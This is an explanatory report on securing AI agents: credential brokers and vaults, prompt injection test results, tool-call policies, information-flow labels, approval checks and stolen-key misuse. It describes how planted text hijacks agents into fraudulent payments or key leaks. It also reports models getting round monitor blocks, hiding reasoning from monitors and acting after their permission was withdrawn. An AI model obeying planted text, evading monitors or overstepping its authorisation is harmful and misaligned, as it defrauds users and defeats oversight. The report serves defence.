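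In an August post, NIST criticised lending an agent a person's credentials, because afterwards nobody can be sure who acted. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, reports that NIST was particularly concerned about financial transactions and the sharing of medical information. NIST recommended short-lived, minimal permissions for agents that run only briefly, and mentioned DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

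Booth (2026) presented NIST's principles for agents on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update counts ten. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. The company should also keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't change.

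NIST recommends combining narrow tokens with a record of who delegated the task and with access decisions made by fixed rules, separately from the agent's own choices. It does not expect narrow tokens alone to stop a confused deputy.

These principles are guidance, not a standard that a product can pass or fail. In November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still listed the work as open for comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI.) The centre plans to test commercially available products and publish a practical guide with example systems. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

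## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A narrow token limits what a thief can do with it, but the agent can still leak it. A credential broker keeps credentials out of the agent's environment, meaning the computer or sandbox where the agent's tools and programs run. The broker is a trusted component that runs outside this environment, holds the credentials, and attaches them to the agent's outgoing requests.

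### How a broker handles a request

Suppose the furniture company moves its payment key from the settings file on the office computer to a broker. The manager enters the key once, along with the payment service's address. When the assistant pays a supplier, the model writes a tool call that names the payment connector, the amount and the account. The host sends the call to the broker without a credential. The broker checks that the request is going to the payment service's address, adds the key and forwards the request. It then returns the service's reply to the host.

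Once the key is removed from the settings file, an assistant that can open files or run commands on the office computer can no longer read it there.

When an agent writes and runs its own programs, those programs look for a key in their environment. The broker can leave a placeholder there, a meaningless string under the key's usual name. The program puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the replacement happens only after the broker has authorised the call. If the agent uses a built-in web tool to bypass the broker, its request has no credential.

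### What an attacker who controls the agent can still do

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely and can succeed by either extracting the credential or misusing it. A broker mainly prevents extraction. An attacker controlling the furniture company's assistant could not copy the payment key, but could ask the broker to pay a stranger. The broker would attach the key because the request would be going to the payment service's correct address.

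An approved address can also receive stolen data. To show the danger of giving an agent a token, Yu and colleagues describe planted text that leads a coding agent to upload code to a public GitHub repository. But a broker that had approved GitHub's address would let the same upload through, because private and public repositories share that address.

The attacker can sometimes get a credential from a service's reply. Some services exchange a long-lived secret for a short-lived token. If a program in the sandbox makes the exchange, the secret stays hidden. However, *Authenticate with vaults*, Anthropic's guide to its own broker, warns that the new token arrives in the sandbox unredacted.

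If the attacker can't copy the key, their access ends when the company shuts the agent down, and until then every use of the key has to go through the broker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for AI agents in healthcare, puts a broker in a separate container beside each agent and limits the rate, size and destination of requests. Limits like these could interrupt an attempt to copy ten thousand customer records, but would not stop a single payment of £4,200.

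Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, propose a broker that lets an agent take particular actions instead of giving it access to an address. The broker makes requests on the agent's behalf, but only if they fit a fixed form. At the furniture company, the form for payments might accept a supplier's name but no account number. This would block a payment to a stranger, but not the payment to Calder Joinery's altered account.

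Yu and colleagues tie each approval to one operation. The agent proposes a payment of a certain amount to a certain account, the user signs that exact proposal on her own device, and the broker then uses the credential within those limits. A hijacked agent can only make proposals. However, the user has to read each one carefully, and an assistant working overnight has to wait for her unless she has authorised another program to sign. Yu and colleagues also compared their protocol with four existing secret managers and credential proxies, using criteria they had written and the products' public documentation, and found that none of the four tied approval to a specific operation.

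### Corvic AI's tests of its own broker

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. They begin with a five-stage account of how an agent's credential comes to harm:

1. Introduction: a user or developer puts a reusable secret in a message, prompt, file or connector setting.
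2. Propagation: the agent's software copies it into the context, history, logs, memory and generated code.
3. Trigger: planted text, a malicious tool's reply or an ordinary model error leads to a request to reveal or misuse it.
4. Execution: a token with broad permissions lets the agent or a thief read, change or delete data.
5. Persistence: a long-lived token goes on working outside the agent and the company's controls.

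A broker can remove the first two stages, because a secret that never enters the agent's environment cannot spread from there. Kenney and colleagues do not claim that it solves the last two. An agent without the secret can still request a destructive operation that the credential permits.

On 27 September 2026 the researchers ran two experiments in the sandbox where the platform runs agents' code. They gave the code a GitHub connector in one experiment and a connector for FRED, an economic data service, in the other, and then looked for the connector's key. The researchers wrote down the result they expected from each probe before running it.

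The code searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly keep credentials. It prepared a request to GitHub and checked whether its header already contained a key. It then contacted up to three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive and would have revealed any key the broker had attached. Finally, it tried the internal addresses from which programs on AWS and Google Cloud machines can obtain credentials.

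None of these searches found a key, and both internal addresses were unreachable. A sandbox with no working broker could have produced the same results, so the researchers also needed a request that succeeded. They got one through the GitHub connector, when GitHub accepted a request from code that held no credential. With that connector still attached, OpenAI's API rejected a request because it contained no key, which suggests that the broker had not sent the GitHub key to the wrong service. All 16 probes gave the expected result.

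The FRED connector failed because its settings told the broker to put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. FRED replied that the key was missing. No key leaked, and Kenney and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured connector "fails closed", meaning that it stops working without exposing anything. This is true of the mistake they found, but if the settings had contained the wrong destination, the broker would have sent a working key to the wrong server. The researchers scored whether connectors worked separately from whether they were secure, so FRED's failure did not lower the 16 of 16.

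The experiments were small, and the company ran them in its own account. The researchers did not repeat the probes to see how results varied, and their searches could have missed keys in unfamiliar formats. They did not test what happens when an approved service redirects a request or is itself hostile. The results are evidence about what an agent's code can reach, but they do not establish that the vault itself is safe, because the researchers did not check how Corvic encrypts the stored keys, separates one customer from another or controls its administrators' access.

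Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a broker. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Use of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Connector misconfiguration | 9 | 6 |
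| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Secret sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Secret found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers say the scores for over-privileged connectors and prompt injection fell least, but by their own figures misconfiguration fell by only three points and prompt injection by 13. Over-privileged connectors and prompt injection do have the highest remaining scores. It is not obvious why the score for over-privileged connectors fell at all, because a token that can edit every record can still do so when it is stored in a vault.

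The drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets depends on people's behaviour. With a broker, the manager has no reason to paste a key into the conversation, but she still can. Kenney and colleagues recommend software that detects and blocks keys in messages, and that offers a quick way to set up a connector instead. They also say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection test on an agent that uses a vault. That would replace the estimate of 12 with a measurement.

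### Brokers from Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vaults for agents that run on their platforms. Anthropic's vaults are in beta, and OpenAI's are part of a service that opened as a public beta on 10 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). AWS's AgentCore Gateway instead sits between a customer's agents and the services they call, according to AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway*.

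| | Anthropic vaults | OpenAI vaults | AWS AgentCore Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secret sits | Anthropic's vault, with a placeholder in the sandbox | OpenAI's vault, with a placeholder in the sandbox | AWS Secrets Manager, a credential store |
| Limits on destinations | A list of hosts for each credential, or no limit | A list of exact hosts for each credential, over encrypted connections only | Services that the customer has added to the gateway |
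| What the platform records | Session transcripts, and notices when a credential is archived, deleted or can't be refreshed | Session events and saved session items | Changes to the gateway by default, individual calls if the customer turns this on |

Both vaults add the token themselves when the agent connects to a remote MCP server, and give programs in the sandbox a placeholder instead. OpenAI separates the list of sites the sandbox may contact from the list of sites that may receive the secret. A site that is only on the first list gets the placeholder.

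A developer can undo much of this protection in the settings. Anthropic lets a credential work with any host, which leaves the sandbox's network policy as the only limit on where the secret can go. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* reports that the network controls held up under testing but that the default policy allows access to the whole internet. If the credential and the network policy both allow any host, planted text could make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would fill in the real key. Anthropic strongly recommends listing the permitted hosts.

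Anthropic's proxy also replaces the placeholder with the real key in the body of a request, unless the developer restricts replacement to the header. An agent that copied the placeholder into a shared document on an approved service could therefore publish the key there.

Placeholders don't work when a program has to calculate a signature from the secret, as it does for many AWS requests. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a secret in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the whole operation.

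On AWS, several services behind one gateway can share a role, a set of permissions that the gateway uses to call them. AWS describes these permissions as the "upper bound" for any authorised caller, so an agent that needs only one service might be able to use the rest. AWS recommends separate gateways for services of different sensitivity, and rules that specify which callers can use each service.

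The AWS logs also have gaps. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* explains that customers have to turn on and pay for records of individual calls. AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* adds that these records leave out the contents of requests and replies. An investigator of the invoice fraud could learn from these records that the assistant had called the gateway on Friday, but not which account it had paid.

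Some products store credentials securely but then hand them to the agent. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity auth manager overview* describes a standard flow in which the vault returns the API key or OAuth token to the agent, which attaches it to the request itself. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, if a customer also uses the company's Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, its AI platform for businesses, the gateway acts as a broker instead and decrypts users' credentials where the agent can't reach them.

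AWS also offers both arrangements. A program can call the function described in AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token* to receive an OAuth token directly. AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says only that agents never have direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens, so a hijacked agent could still leak an access token.

### One store for every key

A broker needs working credentials for every service its agents use, and a platform's broker holds them for many customers. This makes it the same kind of target as the companies that lost their customers' integration tokens. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and applications. In June 2024, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to the secrets users had stored for their hosted applications and advised them to replace their keys. The disclosure does not establish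 that the intruder took or used every secret.

A vault may not stop a thief from using the credentials stored in it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could attach its vaults to a new session. Anthropic never returns the stored secrets, so a thief with the key could not read them but could start an agent that uses them. If a software company kept a vault for each of its customers, one key on its own servers would give access to all of those vaults.

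Yu and colleagues treat breaches of the broker's storage and of its memory as separate threats. Encrypting the stored credentials helps only if the thief can't take the decryption key from the same place. Of the four products they rated, only IronClaw fully met that test. None fully protected credentials in memory, where software normally has to decrypt them before use. In their own protocol, the user's device supplies part of what unlocks the credential with each approval, so a thief who steals only the storage can't unlock it. Protecting credentials in memory still requires special hardware.

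A company can run its own broker, so a break-in exposes only its own keys. But the broker has to be out of the agent's reach. If the furniture company ran one on the office computer under the manager's account, an assistant able to run commands there could probably read the broker's files, just as it could the old settings file. The company would also have to keep the broker updated and off the open internet, unlike the LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated.

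Customers who use a platform's broker may have to give the platform other data as well as their keys. Anthropic does not offer zero data retention for its hosted agents, and keeps their transcripts until the customer deletes them. Customers who run the sandbox themselves can have zero data retention, but they have to build their own proxy to replace the placeholders.

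## Checking actions and data flows outside the model

A credential broker keeps the furniture company's payment key away from the assistant, but it doesn't check whether the company wants a payment. The model might avoid an unwanted payment by recognising planted text and ignoring it. If it doesn't, a program has to apply fixed rules to the payment call, or the manager has to review the call before the money is sent.

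### How well models resist planted text

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, includes a test of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, a security company, takes attacks from competitions it runs, in which people try to hijack models, and plants them in content that an agent reads while writing code, using tools or operating a computer. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment.

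Developers also run Gray Swan's attacks on their own models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the company's results from September. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results from late 2026. All three sources give the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds.

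| Model | At least one success in 15 | Who published the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, so the tests were not identical. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions held up to April 2026, with Astra's safeguards switched on, and the tracker has since moved to a newer version of the benchmark. Small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the best models and Nemotron, which anyone can download and run, is far too large for differences in testing to explain.

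These tests replay existing attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the 15 attempts as 15 different attacks, which differs from one attacker studying each failure and trying again. Participants could adapt in this way in the competition behind the benchmark. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack each agent without its user noticing. Every model failed at least once. The competition paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

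OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks, and trains them to resist those attacks (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But Astra had trained against the same kind of attacker, so the result may overstate how well it would resist an unfamiliar one.

### Why a low failure rate may still be too high

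Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, the formula used earlier for connectors, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, would give a failure rate of about 3% for 15 attempts. The measured rate was 2.0%.

The formula, which assumes independent attempts, is much less accurate for longer attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older model's failure rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, whereas the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. A likely explanation is that some situations resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, so extra attempts add less and less. This only partly helps defenders, because an attacker who finds a vulnerable situation can exploit it at every company with the same set-up.

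An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. If someone emails 10,000 companies whose assistants each fail 0.2% of the time, about 20 attacks should succeed. That assumes the emails are as good as Gray Swan's attacks and that the assistants have tools worth hijacking.

A model's resistance to attack can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

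Safeguards mattered even more when Opus 4.8 controlled a web browser. According to VentureBeat, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without them and 0.5% with them, so a company that runs the same model in its own software may not get the same protection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, up to about 2% of such situations could still be vulnerable.

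A test can also record no successful attacks because the testers did not think of the ones that would work. Claude Code's Auto Mode runs commands after an automatic safety check, without asking the user. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this set-up, and it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The attack did not require telling the model to do anything harmful, so the model had no suspicious instruction to refuse.

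In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long office tasks, PromptArmor claims successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the best models on Gray Swan's test. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its result is a reason not to treat Carbon's 2.5% as the failure rate for a whole working day.

None of these figures covers the fake invoice, which contains no planted command.

### A rule for each tool call

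Progent, a research system, checks each tool call against a policy before the tool runs. The model can still generate any call, but ordinary code determines whether it runs. In *Progent* (2025), a developer either wraps the agent's tools in a few lines of code or routes the agent's model requests through a separate program that applies the policy.

A policy consists of rules that allow or forbid a tool, depending on its inputs, and say what to do instead if the call is blocked. Progent writes its rules in a format based on JSON Schema, a standard way to describe data. In plain words, a rule for the furniture company's payment tool might be:

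```
Tool:       pay_supplier
Allow if:   the account is on the manager's confirmed list
            and the amount is £5,000 or less
Otherwise:  block the call and ask the manager
```

On Friday the assistant requests a payment of £4,200 to the fraudster's account. The amount is under the limit, but the account isn't on the list, so the program blocks the payment. The program doesn't take the email as input, so it would block the payment however convincing the email was.

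The rule works only if the assistant can't edit the list. If the developer had told the program to compare the account with the one in the supplier database, the program would have allowed the payment, because the assistant had already put the false number there on Tuesday.

Rules can also depend on the task. If the manager asks for a summary of her messages, the assistant has no reason to pay anyone, and a policy for that request can forbid the payment tool. Writing a policy for every request by hand would take too long, so Progent can use a language model to write one from the user's request. It can also use a model to update the policy during the task, for example when the result of one call shows that the agent needs access to another file.

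*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that when a model updates the policy automatically, planted text in a tool's result may lead it to loosen the policy. Handwritten policies avoid this but are prone to error, and Progent's guarantees hold only if the policy is correct and complete.

According to the same analysis, Progent checks tool calls but not the text of the agent's replies. It would have missed the image addresses that carried data out of Copilot and Agentforce, because no tool call sent them. A rule applied to one call at a time would also miss the deletion of the patent application in STAC.

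*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes two newer systems that refine this approach. AIRGuard works out what authority each step of a task needs and converts tool calls to a standard form before checking them. Lingering Authority gives an agent temporary permissions and rejects any attempt to reuse them after they expire.

### Following the emailed bank details

A payment rule doesn't need a list of accounts if the software tracks where the account number came from. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, label data and keep the labels attached as the agent uses it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* names FIDES as Microsoft's method for preventing indirect prompt injection with fixed rules.

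Suppose the furniture company's software labels everything from the inbox as untrusted and everything the manager types as trusted. The payment tool's only rule is that the recipient's account number must be labelled as trusted.

| Step | What the software holds | Label on the account number |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the email (Tuesday) | The email's text, including the new number | Untrusted |
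| It picks out the account number | The number alone | Untrusted |
| It saves the number in Calder Joinery's record | The number, with its label beside it | Untrusted |
| It looks up the number to pay the bill (Friday) | The number from the record | Untrusted |
| It asks to pay £4,200 | A payment to that number | Untrusted, so the software refuses |

The model's assessment of the email does not affect the label. If the manager phones Calder Joinery on a number she already had and then types in the bank details herself, the new account number counts as trusted and the payment goes through. A stricter rule would block Tuesday's change to the record, which would also protect other programs that use the database.

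The third row is the weak point in practice because an ordinary customer database has no place to store the label. If Friday's software treats everything in the company's own database as trusted, including the false number, the assistant pays the fraudster.

Labels can also restrict an agent too much. The simplest method gives the whole conversation the label of the least trusted item in it. After the agent reads one email from a stranger, it loses access for the rest of the conversation to every tool that requires trusted data, so it can't even pay a supplier whose details have never changed.

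*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper on FIDES, avoids this by storing some results in variables, which the planning model can refer to by name without reading their contents. For example, the model can tell a tool to take the account number from "invoice_1" while the text of the invoice stays out of its context. FIDES stores a result this way only when adding it to the conversation would change the conversation's label, so the model can still read harmless results directly. If the plan depends on a variable's contents, another step can inspect them and return an answer in a restricted form, such as "yes" or "no", which leaves very little room for planted instructions.

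CaMeL separates planning from reading in a similar way. The model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. Other software runs the program and checks whether each tool call is allowed, given where its data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which can allow or block email as a whole. An agent whose sandbox allows email can be tricked into sending private data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL could allow a message about delivery times and block one sending customer records to an outside address.

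The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a company can use it with any provider's model. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* finds that Python makes the plans hard to analyse before they run. For example, a program can run different steps when an error occurs, which makes it harder to prove that private data never influences something an outsider can see. The paper suggests using a language designed for tracking information.

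Labels don't help when the attacker is the user, as in STAC, because the software would label the harmful requests trusted.

### What protection costs on AgentDojo

A defence could stop every attack by blocking every action, so researchers also measure how much work the agent still completes. AgentDojo, a public test bed from 2024, has an agent use tools for everyday tasks and plants attacks in the data those tools return. It scores successful attacks and completed tasks separately.

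Researchers used AgentDojo to evaluate Progent, CaMeL and FIDES in 2025, but the models and attacks they used are now out of date. A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test as developers train models against similar ones. OpenAI dropped its older tests of planted text in connectors because recent models score almost perfectly on them.

A November 2026 study shows that AgentDojo is still useful but has limits. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes the study's method, PIPETTE, which trains a model to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tried it on small models.

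Standard attacks succeeded against the trained models in less than 0.5% of attempts. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, completed 64.95% of its tasks without attacks, up from 61.86% before training, so the extra caution had not made it less useful. The researchers also tested 40 tasks on which simple attacks had beaten the untrained model. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded on up to four of these tasks (10%).

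PromptGuard is a filter that removes any email or document it considers suspicious. Against one attack, it blocked slightly more than PIPETTE, but the agent completed only 16.19% of the user's tasks because the filter had also removed information the agent needed. At the furniture company, a filter like this might discard a genuine invoice together with the sentence an attacker had added to it.

The same study found that training on more attacks doesn't always make a model safer. One automated attack tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and another produced 4,282. After training on the larger set, the model failed on as many as 19 of the 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 after training on the smaller one. The researchers think the larger set mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. The numbers are small, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A developer's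 claim to have trained a model on thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the attacks are varied.

### Asking a person

The payment rule ends with a request for the manager's approval, and Meta's Rule of Two also falls back on human approval when an agent combines all three risky properties. Approval works best when the software seldom asks for it. Suppose the assistant asks the manager to approve 40 calls a day and one in 5,000 is harmful. She would see a harmful one about every 125 working days, after approving thousands of ordinary ones. She will probably stop reading the prompts long before then, or turn them off, as many experienced users do. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic made Auto Mode the default in Claude Code, according to Heaton, so the automatic check has replaced many of these prompts.

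Another option is for agents to stop and ask the user for approval only before actions with serious consequences. OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy on when to do this, for example before a purchase. It tested the policy in simulated workplace software, with vague instructions and similar-looking records that made mistakes likely.

| Share of tests with an unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
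|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions but made much less difference to Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so the results don't show how often these failures happen in everyday use. The policy also relies on the model to recognise that it should stop, and a hijacked model may not. A rule in the payment tool's code stops the software every time.

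Approval can fail even when the manager reads carefully, because the software may not run what she approved. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the action the agent took. In his example, an approval to change ticket 42 does not cover ticket 99, so the service has to check that the request names the right ticket. Before sending a payment request, the software should check that the account and amount exactly match those the manager saw.

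### Permission that changes before the action

In the other five advisories, the approval was right when the user gave it, but something it depended on changed before the agent acted. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version under the old approval.

The furniture company's manager might approve a payment on Thursday evening for the assistant to make overnight, then withdraw her approval when she hears that the table legs arrived broken. If the assistant has already read the approval and prepared the request, it may send the money anyway. The token is still valid and the bank details haven't changed, so the payment service would probably accept the request.

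Santos-Grueiro's answer is commit-time authorization. The commit is the moment when the action takes lasting effect, such as when the payment service records the transfer. At that moment, the service should have at least one justification for the action that meets all of these conditions:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it depended on are still true.
- Any earlier steps it required are complete.
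- It covers exactly this action, including the target and the contents of the request.
- Nobody has cancelled the route by which the action arrived, such as one branch of a larger task.

A single justification must meet all the conditions. Suppose the manager approves a payment when Calder Joinery's record is at version 7. A colleague then edits the record, creating version 8, and approves the payment again, but later withdraws that approval. Neither approval now justifies the payment, because the only one still in force is the manager's, which was for version 7.

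A faulty program might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current record. Both checks would pass, even though no approval in force covers a payment under version 8. The correct test is ∃J ∀c, where J is a justification and c a condition, which requires a single justification to satisfy every condition. The faulty program tests ∀c ∃J, which allows a different justification to satisfy each condition.

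Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate to make this check. It collects signed statements, which the agent can't write or alter, from the services that hold each fact. If the check ran just before the action, the approval could still change between the two, so the service performs the final check and the action as one indivisible operation. If the approvals are held in a different system, that system issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action.

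He also tested whether models would detect on their own that they had lost permission. Five models worked on 18 service tasks, with instructions that stated the authorisation rule. When they received a notice in time that something had changed, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five usually finished the task without valid permission, even when they could have looked up the change.

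In a separate set of coding tasks, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models fixed bugs and tried to publish the result after somebody had withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only the files accepted all 12 releases, while one that also checked the permission refused them all. After the refusal, the agent published to a permitted test system in 11 of the 12 cases, which the instructions had named as an alternative. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

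The guarantee covers only facts that the policy lists and actions that pass through the protected service. It also requires the services that issue approvals and record versions to be trustworthy. The invoice fraud would still succeed if the manager approved Friday's payment, because her approval would name the fraudster's account.

### Signed payment mandates

A payment involves a shop or supplier, a bank and often a card network, and none of them can see the conversation between the manager and her assistant. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives them signed records, called mandates, as evidence of what the user authorised.

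In the protocol's original design, a user who is present signs a cart mandate, which states the items and the price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part. Anyone who receives a mandate can check its signature to detect whether the agent or somebody else has changed the contents.

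Signed mandates help keep the agent's actions consistent with what the user saw. If planted text leads the agent to change the price or buy something else, its request no longer matches the cart mandate. Signed mandates are also better evidence of what the user wanted than a service's log.

An intent mandate gives weaker protection, since any purchase within its limits is valid. An attacker could steer an agent towards a poor product at just under the maximum price. The user may also change her mind before the mandate expires, so the bank or payment service would still need a way to check just before payment that she hasn't withdrawn it.

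A signature proves that the manager approved a payment to a particular account, but not that the account belongs to Calder Joinery, unless the protocol also ties the account to a supplier whose identity somebody has checked.

### Better models or limits outside them

Researchers and companies disagree about which of these protections to rely on most. OpenAI calls model alignment (training a model to act as its developers and users intend) the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour. It treats monitoring as an additional layer and now applies it whenever customers' agents use tools with Astra.

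The case for relying on models is that they can judge situations for which nobody has written a rule. A good model can notice that an email makes an odd request, keep a web address in its reply from leaking data, and protect a connector that the company added that morning. OpenAI's workplace tests support this, with unauthorised transactions falling from 38.0% with Sol to 6.8% with Astra before any confirmation policy was applied. PIPETTE shows that a model can become more resistant to attack without completing fewer tasks.

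Monitoring also has weaknesses. OpenAI's Codex can use a second model to review risky commands and block them. In a test that began just after such a block, Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, usually by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which monitors read. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and an attacker might plant the same instruction.

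The case for limits outside the model starts from the NCSC's view that current models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. If that is right, better training makes successful attacks rarer without ruling them out, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved. A rule in code works the same way on every attempt. Santos-Grueiro's results support using outside limits for permissions, since capable models attempted actions without valid approval and the protected service blocked them.

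However, someone has to write the rules, and an attack succeeds if they miss a case. Rules can also block legitimate work, such as the first payment to a new supplier. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends combining fixed controls, more resistant models and monitoring, but warns that individual defences rarely combine well. Progent's policy updates are an example, because the fixed rule is only as reliable as the model allowed to change it.

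Existing tests can't settle the disagreement because each measures only part of the problem. Gray Swan compared models but not the rules enforced outside them. PIPETTE's results come from small models, and Santos-Grueiro studied changing permissions but not attackers who keep adapting.

A better test would give the same office work, including supplier payments, to three versions of an agent. One would have the strongest model with monitoring, another would have an ordinary model with outside rules, and the third would have the strongest model with both monitoring and outside rules. Skilled attackers would know how each version worked and have thousands of attempts. They could use false information as well as planted commands. The researchers would measure the money and records lost and the share of genuine work completed.

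If losses from the strongest-model version stayed close to zero as attempts increased, outside rules would add cost for little benefit. If its losses kept rising while the rules kept preventing them, the company would need the rules for any action it couldn't undo. The rules would also have to leave the agent useful, because a manager whose assistant refused a third of genuine invoices would go back to paying the bills herself, even if it never paid a fraudster.

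## Misuse, detection and revocation after a leak

A thief who copies the payment key from the furniture company's settings file can send requests directly to the payment service, where the rules in the assistant's software don't apply. The company's losses depend on how soon the thief uses the key and how soon someone cancels it.

### Seconds and minutes

A honeypot is a decoy computer used to attract attackers. The security researcher hrbrmstr, in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes honeypots that offered fake settings files containing AWS canary tokens. On 29 August 2026, one honeypot gave 17 sets of these credentials to a machine in Tokyo, which was using them within ten seconds to call one of Amazon's cheapest AI models. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another key and also tried it after ten seconds. Every call to a model failed because the account behind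 the keys blocks all such calls.

The thieves' software also searched for the files where Claude Desktop and Cursor store their connector settings. The ten seconds cover only the time between the theft and the first use, so they don't show how long a real key stays exposed before someone finds it. One person may also have owned all the machines.

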